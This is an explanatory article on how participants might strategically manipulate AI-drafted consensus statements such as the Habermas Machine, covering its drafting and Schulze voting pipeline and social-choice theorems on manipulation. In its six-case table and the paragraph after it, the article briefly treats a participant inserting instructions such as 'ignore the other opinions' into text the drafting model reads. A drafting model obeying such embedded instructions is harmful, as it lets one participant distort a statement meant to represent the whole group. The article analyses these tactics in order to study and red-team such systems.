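# Strategic participation in AI-drafted consensus statements

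## How a machine drafts a group statement

An AI-drafted consensus statement is a text that a language model writes to express a group's common position, based on its members' written opinions. Systems that write such statements usually produce several drafts, choose one by some form of vote, and invite participants to criticise it so that the model can revise it into the final group statement. Researchers have suggested uses including citizens' assemblies, party platforms and international negotiations.

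Strategic participation in such a system means giving it something other than one's real view to influence the result. A participant might overstate an opinion, rank the drafts insincerely, or agree with friends on what to criticise. Whether any of this works depends on how the system uses each piece of input.

The best-studied system is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

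### From private opinions to a first winner

Participants work in groups, typically of five, on a question of public policy such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words giving a position and usually some reasons for it. The average length is 65 words. Participants don't see each other's paragraphs. This imitates what mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party alone before proposing terms to all of them.

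All the paragraphs then go to the generator, the language model that writes drafts. It is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Tessler and colleagues trained it further on opinions from earlier groups, paired with group statements that participants had rated as high quality. Given the question and the five opinions, it produces sixteen drafts. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the drafts may lean towards different compromises. The design excludes exact duplicates but does not ensure that the drafts cover the range of opinion in the group.

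Sixteen drafts are too many for people to read and rank with care, so a second model does the first round of sorting. This is the preference predictor, which the papers call a personalised reward model. It is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. Its input is the question, one participant's paragraph and one draft, and its output is a single number, higher the more that participant is likely to agree with the draft. The training data were rankings by real participants, broken up into pairs, and the fit follows a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If two drafts receive the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the participant prefers draft 1 to draft 2 is

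e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Sorting the sixteen scores gives a predicted ranking for that participant, and doing the same for everyone gives five predicted rankings.

The machine now runs a simulated election. It treats the five predicted rankings as ballots, counts them with the Schulze voting rule, and keeps only the winner. The group never sees the other fifteen drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine runs this cycle four times and sends the four winning drafts to the participants. The participants then rank these drafts themselves, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from their actual rankings.

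In the experiments, the machine wrote sixteen drafts per simulated election, according to the *Science* paper. With four cycles, it wrote 64 drafts before each ranking by participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, mentions 32 drafts per election, but only as an example in a general description of how such a machine works.

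The exact number of drafts may not matter much. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports no clear improvement when a Habermas-style procedure using a small open model was tested with anything from 1 to 50 drafts. The test used an automatic score based on how improbable the text is under a language model, with lower scores being better. On one version of this score, the procedure scored 15.54 with a single draft and 15.55 with fifty. No human participants judged the statements, so the results are limited evidence about endorsement. When Tessler, Bakker and colleagues removed parts of their own machine and asked people to judge the output, they found that the simulated election contributed more than any other part to the statements that groups endorsed.

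### The Schulze rule

Markus Schulze proposed the rule in 1997, and organisations such as the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation have used it for internal votes. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines it through pairwise contests. In a contest between two drafts, the one that more voters rank above the other wins. A draft that wins all of its contests wins the election, but there may be no such draft.

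Suppose nine people rank three drafts, A, B and C:

- Four people rank them A, B, C.
- Three people rank them C, A, B.
- Two people rank them B, C, A.

Draft A beats draft B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each draft loses to one of the others.

Schulze's method resolves this by considering chains of wins as well as direct wins. A beats B with 7 supporters and B beats C with 6, so there is a chain from A to C. A chain is only as strong as its weakest win, so this one has strength 6. The strongest chain from C back to A is C's direct win, with strength 5, so A prevails over C despite losing to it head to head. A also prevails over B, because A's direct win has strength 7 and the chain from B through C to A has strength 5. A therefore wins the election. In general, one draft prevails over another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest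 chain back, and a draft wins if no other prevails over it. Schulze proves that at least one such draft always exists, although ties can happen.

The *Science* paper uses the Schulze rule rather than a simpler one because of a property called independence of clones. Sixteen samples from one model will include many near-copies, and under a rule that counts only first choices, five versions of a popular compromise could split its support and let a less popular text win. The Schulze rule prevents this for true clones. Chooi and colleagues call the property brittle because it requires every voter to treat the copies alike, and they point to a known election in which drafts that were only almost clones changed the outcome. They also object that the rule is majoritarian, so a slight majority can override everyone else.

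An online explainer of the study, *habermas machine*, gives robustness to strategic voting as a second reason for the choice. Voters can still manipulate the Schulze rule, meaning that in at least one situation some voter does better by ranking insincerely. The same is true of practically every other ranked voting rule that anyone would want to use. But rankings do remove the incentive to exaggerate, because they don't record how strongly people like or dislike each draft. An earlier version of the machine added up estimates of how much each person liked each draft, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that such a system may reward participants who dramatically overstate their likes and dislikes.

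### Critiques, revision and the final choice

Each participant reads the winning draft from the first round and privately writes a one-paragraph critique of it. The generator uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to write revised drafts. The preference predictor makes new predictions using each person's critique as well as their opinion. After another set of simulated elections, the participants rank the revised drafts, and the Schulze rule selects a revised winner. Finally, each participant says whether the initial or the revised winner is better. The whole sequence takes about fifteen minutes per question. The protocol stops there, although the design would allow further rounds.

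Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six people who were, as far as anyone knows, sincere. They randomly assigned one member of each group to write group statements, with some training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's lead was real but modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The comparison did not include a critique round for either side.

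The critique round brought a larger gain. In three separate cohorts, participants chose the revised winner over the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether people simply preferred the later statement, or the one they had put more work into, the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised drafts came from a machine that had not received them. Groups ranked the drafts based on critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. The revised statements also gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, which the initial ones had not done.

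Groups also ended up closer to agreement than they began. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group widened by about eight percentage points on average. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such shift. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, produced similar results.

### Where a participant can act on the result

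A participant in the Habermas Machine has three kinds of influence, and the same paragraph of text can exercise two of them at once.

A participant can influence which drafts exist. Each person's opinion and critique go into the generator with everyone else's, so one person's paragraph can change all sixteen drafts for the whole group. Getting one favourable draft into the pool may be enough to change the outcome. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a pool with 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The Schulze rule ignores the number of such clones, so the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones.

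A participant's written opinion also affects the predicted rankings. It changes only that participant's simulated ballot, one of five, but the ballot helps decide which drafts the group sees. The predictor fills in this ballot based on the written opinion, so exaggerating can backfire. An overstated opinion may pull the drafts in the desired direction, but it may also lead the predictor to rank low a compromise that the participant would have gladly accepted.

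The last is ordinary voting over a short list. Participants rank the initial drafts, then rank the revised ones, and finally choose between the two winners. They can read the options and do not have to guess how a model will interpret their words, but their rankings cannot restore a draft that a simulated election has already eliminated.

When participants write their opinions, they have seen only the question. By the critique stage, they have read four drafts, each reflecting what the others wrote, and they know which one won. They are therefore much better placed to write strategically in the critique than in the opinion.

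On Habermolt, a public platform described by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users and write the drafts themselves, without a central generator. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion and ranks the drafts, and the Schulze rule again picks the winner. An agent can read all the opinions and submit its own draft if it judges that an important position is missing. Agents can therefore directly influence which drafts exist, with full knowledge of what the others have written. Users can change their agent's opinion, ranking or draft at any time, and the platform then recounts. Low and colleagues recognise that, because the same actors write the drafts and vote on them, the wish to win may distort the attempt to represent the user.

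The designers of the Habermas Machine acknowledge that it has the same weakness. The *Science* paper lists, among the faults of ordinary debate, that some people adopt extreme views to gain more influence, and it says that fair use of the machine depends on participants being willing to contribute in good faith. In January 2026 Tessler, Evans and colleagues wrote more explicitly that the machine "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences", and that if people misrepresent their opinions, the group statement may not reflect the true common ground. They consider the effects hard to predict because the system is so complex, and think some participants might learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, even without understanding how the machine works. They call for research and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) to establish what rational strategic behaviour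 would look like here, how likely it is, and whether designers can detect it or remove the incentive for it.

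## What counts as strategic participation

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) defines strategic voting as misrepresenting one's preferences to get a result one prefers. This definition is easy to apply to rankings, because someone who prefers draft A to B and B to C has exactly one truthful ballot. It is harder to apply when people write their opinions. Someone writing a paragraph about the voting age could write a dozen honest versions that differ in emphasis, tone and what they leave out, and could choose the one most likely to produce the result they want.

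### Honest ballots and honest paragraphs

Gibbard proved the main theorem on strategic voting for game forms, a wider class of procedures that includes any scheme in which the outcome depends on what each player does. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Vlek (2009) points out that a game form does not specify which action is honest. Calling a game form manipulable therefore requires an added rule that matches each player's preferences to the action that honestly expresses them. This rule is obvious for ranked ballots, but there is no agreed rule for written paragraphs.

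Sincere and strategic participation are hard to separate even when people submit ballots rather than prose. In approval voting, people tick as many candidates as they like, and a ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every ticked candidate to every unticked one. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C can therefore sincerely tick A alone, or both A and B, and can choose between these ballots purely to influence the result. Endriss notes in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the standard theorem on strategic voting assumes each preference order has only one sincere vote, which isn't true of approval voting.

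A participant misreports in text by submitting a message that does not honestly express their view and that they chose for its effect on the result. A message is honest if the writer holds every view it expresses, at roughly the strength expressed. The standard is approximate because strength of opinion has no natural unit. Under this definition, a clumsy writer may misstate their view without misreporting, and someone who chooses which of their real views to mention in order to influence the result is not misreporting either.

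*Sincere Voting with Cardinal Preferences* (2007) gives a stricter definition, in which sincere behaviour is whatever would be best for a voter if the conditions for voting strategically vanished. Applied to text, this would mean comparing a participant's paragraph with the one they would have written if they had no chance of swinging the result. Selective emphasis would then count as insincere. But people give reasons largely to persuade, and someone whose paragraph could not affect the result might not bother to give any. It seems better to keep "misreport" for messages outside the honest set, and to use "strategic" more broadly, for any message chosen for its effect rather than because it best states the writer's view.

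### Measuring gains when drafts are random

Some notation makes this more precise. Number the participants from 1 to n, and let X be the set of all statements the system could return. Participant i values statement x at u_i(x), and sends a message m_i, which may be a ranking, a paragraph or a series of both. The procedure f takes everyone's messages and returns a lottery over X, meaning a probability for each statement. If chance plays no role, one statement has probability 1. Write H_i for participant i's set of honest messages and m_−i for the messages of everyone else. A misreport m_i′ brings a gain if, for every honest message m_i in H_i,

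E[u_i(f(m_i′, m_−i))] > E[u_i(f(m_i, m_−i))],

where E is the average over the procedure's random choices. The words "every honest message" matter here. If a well-chosen set of true reasons would have done just as well, the participant gained nothing by misreporting. (A procedure is strategyproof if no such gain is ever possible.)

The average is needed because the same five opinions can produce different drafts on two runs. A participant who exaggerates and then sees a favourable statement may just have been lucky. Participants also have to write before they know how the draws will turn out, so they are choosing between lotteries over possible statements.

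*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) uses expected utility to judge gains under voting rules with a random element. A ranking then no longer contains enough information to tell who gains. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh) gives the example of a voter who prefers a to b and b to c, choosing between b for certain and a coin flip between a and c. If the voter values the three at 3, 2 and 0, b is worth 2 and the coin flip 1.5. If the values are 3, 1 and 0, the coin flip is better. Suppose an honest opinion would lead to a safe compromise, while an exaggerated one would lead to either the participant's favourite statement or the worst one. Of two participants with identical rankings, one could then expect to gain by exaggerating and the other to lose.

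Honest answers can be random too. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a related setting, in which several people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model on their answers. They treat a truthful person's answers as random draws that depend on that person's real preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, and a strategic person's answers as draws based on false preferences. They define misreporting by the preferences behind the draws rather than by single answers, because otherwise it would be hard to distinguish manipulation from someone correcting a noisy answer. One odd ranking is therefore very weak evidence against the person who submitted it.

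### Reporting preferences and sending messages

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions, distinguishes direct from indirect mechanisms. In a direct mechanism, participants report their private information, such as their preferences, and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome. In an indirect mechanism, they can send other kinds of messages. Ranking four drafts in the Habermas Machine is a direct report of preferences about those four. The opinion and critique stages are indirect because participants write prose instead of listing their preferences over all possible statements, and the preference predictor estimates those preferences.

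The revelation principle connects the two. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. If a person with private information t sends the message m(t) in equilibrium, a new mechanism can ask people for t and then send m(t) for them. Anyone who could gain by falsely reporting t′ in the new mechanism could have gained by sending m(t′) in the old one, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

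Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes this as a trusted mediator who hears from everyone in confidence, works out what lies they would have told, and acts on those lies. A drafting system like this would ask participants for their real views, including any concessions they would accept, and then write the slanted paragraph each of them would have written. Participants would have no reason to lie, but the group would get the same statement as before. The principle therefore helps work out what any system could achieve, but it doesn't remove the effects of strategic writing.

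Myerson's bargaining example shows how a mediator can reward overstatement. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and neither side knows the other's. The mediator proposes a sale at the midpoint of the two stated values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 and expects the buyer to be honest does better by lying. If the seller is honest, the price will be $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If the seller claims a value of $80, the sale falls through half the time but otherwise brings in $90, for an average profit of $45.

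Other plans make honesty an equilibrium. Among those that treat the buyer and seller symmetrically, the best one loses a mutually beneficial sale with probability 1/12. It also works only if the two report separately. If the $0 seller first learned that the buyer had reported $100, the seller would earn about $67 on average by lying and $50 by being honest. The comparison is only suggestive, since a group statement isn't a price. But participants in the Habermas Machine partly see each other's reports when they read the drafts, just before they write their critiques.

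The principle has several limits. The direct mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. The usual version of the principle makes honesty best only on average, given what a participant expects of the others. Conitzer and Walsh explain that the principle produces a strategyproof mechanism only if each participant in the original mechanism has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. They also report a criticism that the principle assumes unlimited computing ability. In some cases a mechanism that gives participants a reason to lie does better than every truthful one, because they cannot work out their best lie. In drafting systems, people also cannot state preferences over every possible text, and nobody has worked out the equilibrium among strategic writers.

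### Six cases

Suppose a participant mildly opposes lowering the voting age to 16 but would accept it for local elections. The table classifies six things the participant might do. An action is "deceptive" if it is intended to create a false belief about what the participant thinks. The observer can read everything the participant submits.

| What the participant does | Strategic? | Deceptive? | Could an observer tell? |
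|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the change a disaster for democracy | Yes | Yes, unless readers expect hyperbole | Rarely |
| Objects to administrative costs they don't care about | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Leaves out that they would accept local elections | Yes, if done for effect | Depends on what the system asked | No |
| Gives only the true reasons likely to persuade | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Reads a draft and comes to support the change | No | No | Not from the text alone |
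| Tells the model to ignore the other opinions | Yes | Not in itself | Usually |

Exaggeration is the clearest form of misreporting, but it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary speech. People say "disaster" when they mean "bad idea", and readers allow for the exaggeration. A model trained on ordinary opinions may have learned to make a similar adjustment. If so, it could underestimate how strongly an unusually restrained writer holds a view.

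A participant can gain by inventing an objection that reflects no view they hold. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which one person gains great influence over a trained model by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody, themselves included, so the others' reports don't offset theirs. They built the example to show how badly training can go, so it doesn't show that the tactic is common or that it works on a drafting system. Still, a made-up objection to a minor clause might also go unopposed if no other participant cares about the clause.

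Hiding a concession is harder to judge. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as including propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without holding them as deep personal beliefs. The system therefore needs information about what participants would accept. But an instruction to "give your opinion" does not clearly cover this, and negotiators normally keep their fallback positions to themselves. If the question were "What compromise could you live with?", a participant who had one in mind but answered "None" would be misreporting. Designers can therefore change what counts as misreporting by changing the question.

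Choosing reasons because they are persuasive is not misreporting if the writer believes them. Our participant may oppose the change mostly out of irritation with teenagers, but write instead about the age at which people can sign contracts. If they think the contract argument is sound, the paragraph is honest, though it poorly reflects their motives. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI coach could help people put their views into words, partly to reduce the advantage of the more articulate. Such a coach might well end up choosing persuasive reasons for everyone.

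Strategic participation is hard to detect because it can look like a real change of mind. Someone who overstates their opinion at the start, then gives the top rank to the compromise they had wanted all along, leaves the same record as someone who held a fierce opinion and softened. Groups in the Habermas Machine experiments did end up closer to agreement, so an observer can't assume that everyone with this record was being strategic.

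Instructions to the model differ from the other cases because a command is neither true nor false. The participant is trying to change how the system treats other people's input. Anyone who reads the submissions can easily spot a blatant attempt, but the other participants don't get to read them. Milder attempts are harder to spot because a critique is supposed to ask for changes. A participant can legitimately write "The statement should mention local elections", but not "Treat the other critiques as minor", even if both appear in the same polite paragraph.

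### Is it wrong?

When critics told the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda that voters could manipulate his voting rule, he replied that he had intended it only for honest men. Dowding and van Hees (2006) retell the story in *In Praise of Manipulation*, but they defend manipulation. In one of their examples, supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election because they thought Nader could not win and wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation because these people were trying to elect the candidate they voted for. They compare it to buying beer because one cannot afford champagne.

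Insincere manipulation means backing one option to help another. In Dowding and van Hees's example, a committee keeps the status quo unless some alternative has more first places than any other option. One member likes the status quo best but sees that alternative z is about to win, so she votes for alternative y to create a tie, which preserves the status quo. Dowding and van Hees prove that under plurality rule, where the option with the most first places wins, any group that can manipulate can also do so sincerely. The proof concerns rankings and does not apply to paragraphs, but the distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation does. A participant who argues for the local-elections compromise because full rejection is out of reach acts like the Nader supporters, while one who invents an objection to a popular draft so that a different draft wins acts like the committee member.

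Dowding and van Hees also think manipulation can be good for democracy. Tactical voters have to learn how the system works and what other people want, and they may form coalitions. To complaints that tactical voting favours the skilled, wastes effort and hides people's preferences, they reply that the underlying problem is usually unequal information. Conitzer and Walsh, who use "manipulation" as a neutral technical term, are more worried about it. They argue that a well-liked candidate can lose because everyone expects it, and that nobody then learns how much support the candidate had. Voters who know less cast less effective votes. Even if everyone were equally good at tactics, they would all be better off if nobody spent time on them.

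For AI drafting, the critics seem to have the stronger case. Participants in the Habermas Machine cannot talk to each other or form coalitions within the process, and much of what a tactical writer would learn is how a particular model responds to particular phrases, which teaches little about civic life. The loss of information also matters more than it does in an election. An election decided by tactical votes still fills the office, but a group statement is meant to describe what the participants agree on, and misreported views can make it false.

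In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas separates communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get a result out of one another. People engaged in communicative action implicitly claim to mean what they say, and their listeners can challenge them on it. Agreement reached in this way has an authority that a result won by manoeuvring lacks, which is a further reason for concern about strategic participation. But Habermas also allows for openly strategic action that involves no deception, such as bargaining in which everyone knows what the others are doing.

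The Habermas Machine fits awkwardly into this scheme. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that it confines participation to an individual, private space and reduces people's role to producing and evaluating opinions. Privacy can make participants more honest, since they have less reason to say what will make them look good, but it also means that nobody can ask them to defend a claim. Participants still seem to owe one another sincerity, even though they address only a machine, because they know the others will read the result as an account of what people in their group accept.

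How sincere participants should be depends on what the organisers have told everyone the process is for. Delegates using such a system to negotiate an international agreement would expect one another to conceal the concessions they are willing to make. Members of a citizens' assembly who were asked to help find common ground would have good reason to feel cheated by the same behaviour.

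## Strategyproofness and why it cannot be had in full

A procedure is strategyproof if honesty is every participant's best choice. Organisers using such a procedure would not have to rely on good faith. Theorems from the 1970s show that almost no acceptable way of choosing among three or more statements is strategyproof, but they don't show how often or how easily a participant could gain by misreporting.

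### The definition

In the notation introduced earlier, a procedure f is strategyproof if, for every participant i, every set of values u_i, every combination of messages m_−i from the others and every misreport m_i′, some honest message m_i in H_i does at least as well:

E[u_i(f(m_i, m_−i))] ≥ E[u_i(f(m_i′, m_−i))].

Strategyproofness is a strict requirement because it must hold whatever a participant wants and whatever the others send, including lies and nonsense. When it holds and each participant has only one honest message, as with a ranked ballot, participants can report what they think without guessing what others will do.

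A weaker version of strategyproofness tolerates small gains from misreporting. If each participant's values are scaled so that the worst statement is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a procedure is ε-strategyproof when no misreport beats the best honest message by more than ε. Setting ε to 0 gives the full definition. A procedure can achieve a small ε by mostly ignoring the participants. For example, one that publishes a fixed text nine times out of ten and holds a real vote the tenth time limits every gain to 0.1.

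### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the central result independently, and Gibbard restated it compactly in 1977. Suppose voters rank the options, and a rule that makes no use of chance picks a single winner. Then at least one of the following is true:

- The rule is manipulable.
- Some voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
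- No more than two options can ever win.

It makes no difference whether voters may rank options as equal.

One proof uses Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem, an approach Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* also mentions. It starts with any strategyproof rule under which at least three options can win. We compare options x and y by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping the order in which each voter placed them, and seeing which one the rule picks. Because nobody can gain by misreporting, these comparisons form a consistent group ranking, in which the order of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow had shown that, with three or more options, any such ranking that also respects unanimous preferences must copy the ballot of one particular voter, the dictator.

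The theorem's conditions are easy to check for the stage where participants in the Habermas Machine rank four drafts. Any of the four can win, because a draft wins if everyone ranks it first. If the generator kept producing near-copies of one compromise, participants would have little reason to misreport their rankings, but the vote would also serve little purpose.

The theorem also assumes that participants may hold any ranking. There are 24 ways to rank four drafts, and a designer can't rule any of them out in advance. A participant might even rank a compromise below both extremes. For example, they might want to lower the voting age for every election, accept no change as second best, and dislike the local-elections compromise most because it creates two classes of voter.

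The machine has no dictator either, because the Schulze rule gives all five ballots the same weight. Once the drafts and ballots are fixed, chance plays a role only when drafts tie. So there must be some combination of ballots where a participant gains by ranking insincerely.

### A five-person example

Five participants rank three drafts, A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C; one ranks them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, B. The fifth participant's true ranking is B, A, C. The table shows the result of each contest between two drafts when the fifth participant reports honestly and when they report B, C, A instead.

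| Contest | Fifth reports B, A, C (honest) | Fifth reports B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 4–1 | B wins 4–1 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |

If everyone is honest, A beats both other drafts and wins. The misreport reverses only the contest between A and C, which creates a cycle. A still beats B directly with strength 3, but a chain now runs from B through C to A, and its weakest win also has strength 3, so neither A nor B prevails over the other. C drops out because B beats it directly with strength 4, while the chain from C through A to B has only strength 3. A and B therefore tie.

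If a coin toss breaks the tie, the fifth participant gets their favourite draft, B, half the time and their second choice, A, the other half. If they had reported honestly, they would have got A for certain, so they gain from misreporting however slightly they prefer B. If they value B at 1, A at 0.6 and C at 0, misreporting raises their expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. The gain approaches 0.5 as the value of A falls towards 0, so for groups of five the Schulze rule with coin tosses is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below one half.

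The toss matters to this argument because, if the organisers always settled ties in favour of the draft produced first, the fifth participant might gain nothing or might win outright. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule that allows ties can be manipulated until one specifies how to break them.

The fifth participant can do no better than a tie, because A wins alone on the other four ballots. One extra voter can make an option the sole Schulze winner only if it already wins or ties for the win on everyone else's ballots, as Parkes and Xia pointed out in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (2012).

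The misreport can also backfire. Suppose the participant who ranked B, C, A had ranked C, B, A instead. With an honest fifth ballot, A still wins. With the misreport, all three contests end 3–2 and form a cycle, so all three drafts tie, including the one the fifth participant likes least. With values of 1, 0.6 and 0, a three-way draw is worth about 0.53 to them, less than the 0.6 from honesty. The fifth participant has to know how the others ranked the drafts, because a mistake about one pair on one ballot is enough to turn a gain into a loss.

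### Why prose is no escape

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rankings, but participants mostly give a drafting system text. Gibbard's more general theorem of 1973 applies to every game form, whatever kind of message the players send. A strategy can be a complete plan, such as "write this paragraph, rank the drafts by this method, and if a draft of this type wins, send this critique".

In Vlek's definitions, a strategy is dominant for a player if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference ordering they might have. A dictator is a player who can force any possible outcome by choosing the right strategy. Gibbard proved that a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes always has a dictator.

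If the Habermas Machine's random choices are fixed in advance, the same inputs always produce the same drafts, and the machine is a game form with an enormous number of possible outcomes. Unless one participant can force any outcome they choose, at least one participant must, for some set of preferences, have a best strategy that depends on what the others do. Replacing the rankings with scores, essays or an interview with a chatbot would not change this.

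The theorem shows that no single message is always best, but it does not show that participants must sometimes lie to get the best result, because one view has many honest expressions. If the honest set H_i is very large, it could in principle contain a best reply to everything the others might send. The procedure would then count as strategyproof under the definition above, although participants would still have to work out which of their true reasons to mention. Approval voting, which allows several sincere ballots, comes close to this in some cases. For prose, nobody has proved that honest writers always have such a reply, and it seems unlikely in any system that responds to strength of feeling.

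### Why chance is no escape

The Habermas Machine uses chance when it writes drafts. Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers procedures in which voters rank a finite set of options and the ballots determine each option's probability of winning. Gibbard gives three examples of strategyproof schemes and calls them unattractive.

One strategyproof method is to draw a ballot at random and choose whatever it ranks first. Voters have no reason to lie, because their ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then whatever they ranked first wins. Another is to draw two options at random and choose the one that a majority of the ballots ranks higher. A false ranking can then change the result only by replacing the option the voter prefers with the other one. The last is to toss a coin to choose between these two methods.

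Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme of this type is a lottery over simpler schemes, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options, and the scheme never picks one that every voter ranks below the same alternative, it must choose a dictator at random.

Choosing a random dictator is an especially bad way to find common ground. Suppose each of five participants has a favourite statement, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all five value a shared compromise at 0.8. Picking one ballot at random gives each participant an expected value of only 0.2, and the compromise can never win because nobody ranks it first. More generally, Gibbard showed that a strategyproof scheme with three or more options must give all the power to one fixed person if it is to avoid lotteries that everyone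 would swap for another lottery. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproofness also involves a trade-off when developers train models on human feedback.

The 1977 theorem assumes ranked ballots, so it does not directly cover a system that combines chance with free text. Electowiki lists two later results, one by Gibbard in 1978 and one by Aanund Hylland, that extend the 1973 theorem to procedures in which chance affects the outcome. The Habermas Machine also does not resemble a lottery over one-person and two-option schemes, because all five participants' paragraphs shape every draft. If they didn't, a participant would probably not call the result a group statement.

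### Restricting the choice to two options

A majority vote between two fixed drafts is strategyproof, because voting for the draft one likes less can only help that draft. The last step of the Habermas Machine resembles such a vote. Participants compare the initial winner with the revised one, and at that point nobody has a reason to misstate which they prefer.

But the two drafts must not depend on anything the participants did earlier. In the Habermas Machine, they depend on the participants' opinions, rankings and critiques, so participants can still try to influence which two drafts reach the final vote.

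Voters can manipulate even a series of simple two-way votes. Suppose three people rank three drafts, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. They vote first between A and B, then between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B but loses to C, the first person's last choice. If the first person instead votes insincerely for B in the first round, B beats A and then C, so that person gets their second choice.

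An organiser could avoid this by writing both drafts before hearing from anyone. The procedure would then be an ordinary referendum, and whoever wrote the question would have most of the power.

### Opinions on a line

A more useful exception arises when opinions differ along a single scale. Suppose five people give the voting age they think best, and their answers are 16, 16, 17, 18 and 21. The organisers choose the median, 17. The person who wants 21 could claim to want 30, but the median would stay at 17. They could move it only by naming an age below 17, which would pull the result further from what they want. The same is true in reverse for the people who want 16, so no one gains by lying. If the organisers used the average instead, the person who wants 21 could pull the result closer to 21 by claiming to want 30.

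Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). They work when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Moulin showed that, in this case, a designer can create a whole family of strategyproof rules by adding fixed artificial votes before taking the median. The designer can therefore favour caution without giving anyone a reason to lie. With five participants and four artificial votes at the bottom of the scale, the median of all nine votes is the lowest age that any participant named. With two at the bottom and two at the top, it is the ordinary median of the participants' votes.

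The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out because it limits the preferences people may have. It would fail for the participant who dislikes the local-elections compromise more than either extreme. To use it in a drafting system, someone would also have to place texts on a line. Tessler and colleagues did something like this to check whether group statements were fair. They converted each text into a list of 768 numbers and measured how far it lay along the direction from "I disagree" to "I agree". The scores for participants' opinions correlated with the positions they had reported on a rating scale (r = 0.64), and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions.

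A correlation of 0.64 means that the scores account for about 41% of the variation in people's reported positions. That is good enough for studying averages over hundreds of groups, but it's a weak basis for promising any one participant that honesty is best. The median's guarantee applies to the number that enters the calculation, so a restrained writer whom the model underrates may have to exaggerate to be scored at their true position. The organisers could ask participants for a number instead, but they would still need a text to go with the resulting position.

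### Several dimensions at once

Group statements usually cover more than one matter. The obvious extension is to take the median on each dimension separately. This remains strategyproof if people's preferences on one dimension don't depend on the result on another, but they often do.

Suppose three people are deciding the voting age and how many hours of civics schools should teach each week, by taking the median answer on each issue. The first wants a voting age of 18 and no civics, but would want three hours if 16-year-olds could vote. The other two both want a voting age of 16, one with no civics and one with three hours. If everyone reports their ideal combination honestly, the result is 16 and zero hours. If the first person instead claims to want three hours, the result is 16 and three hours, which that person prefers because they can't change the voting age.

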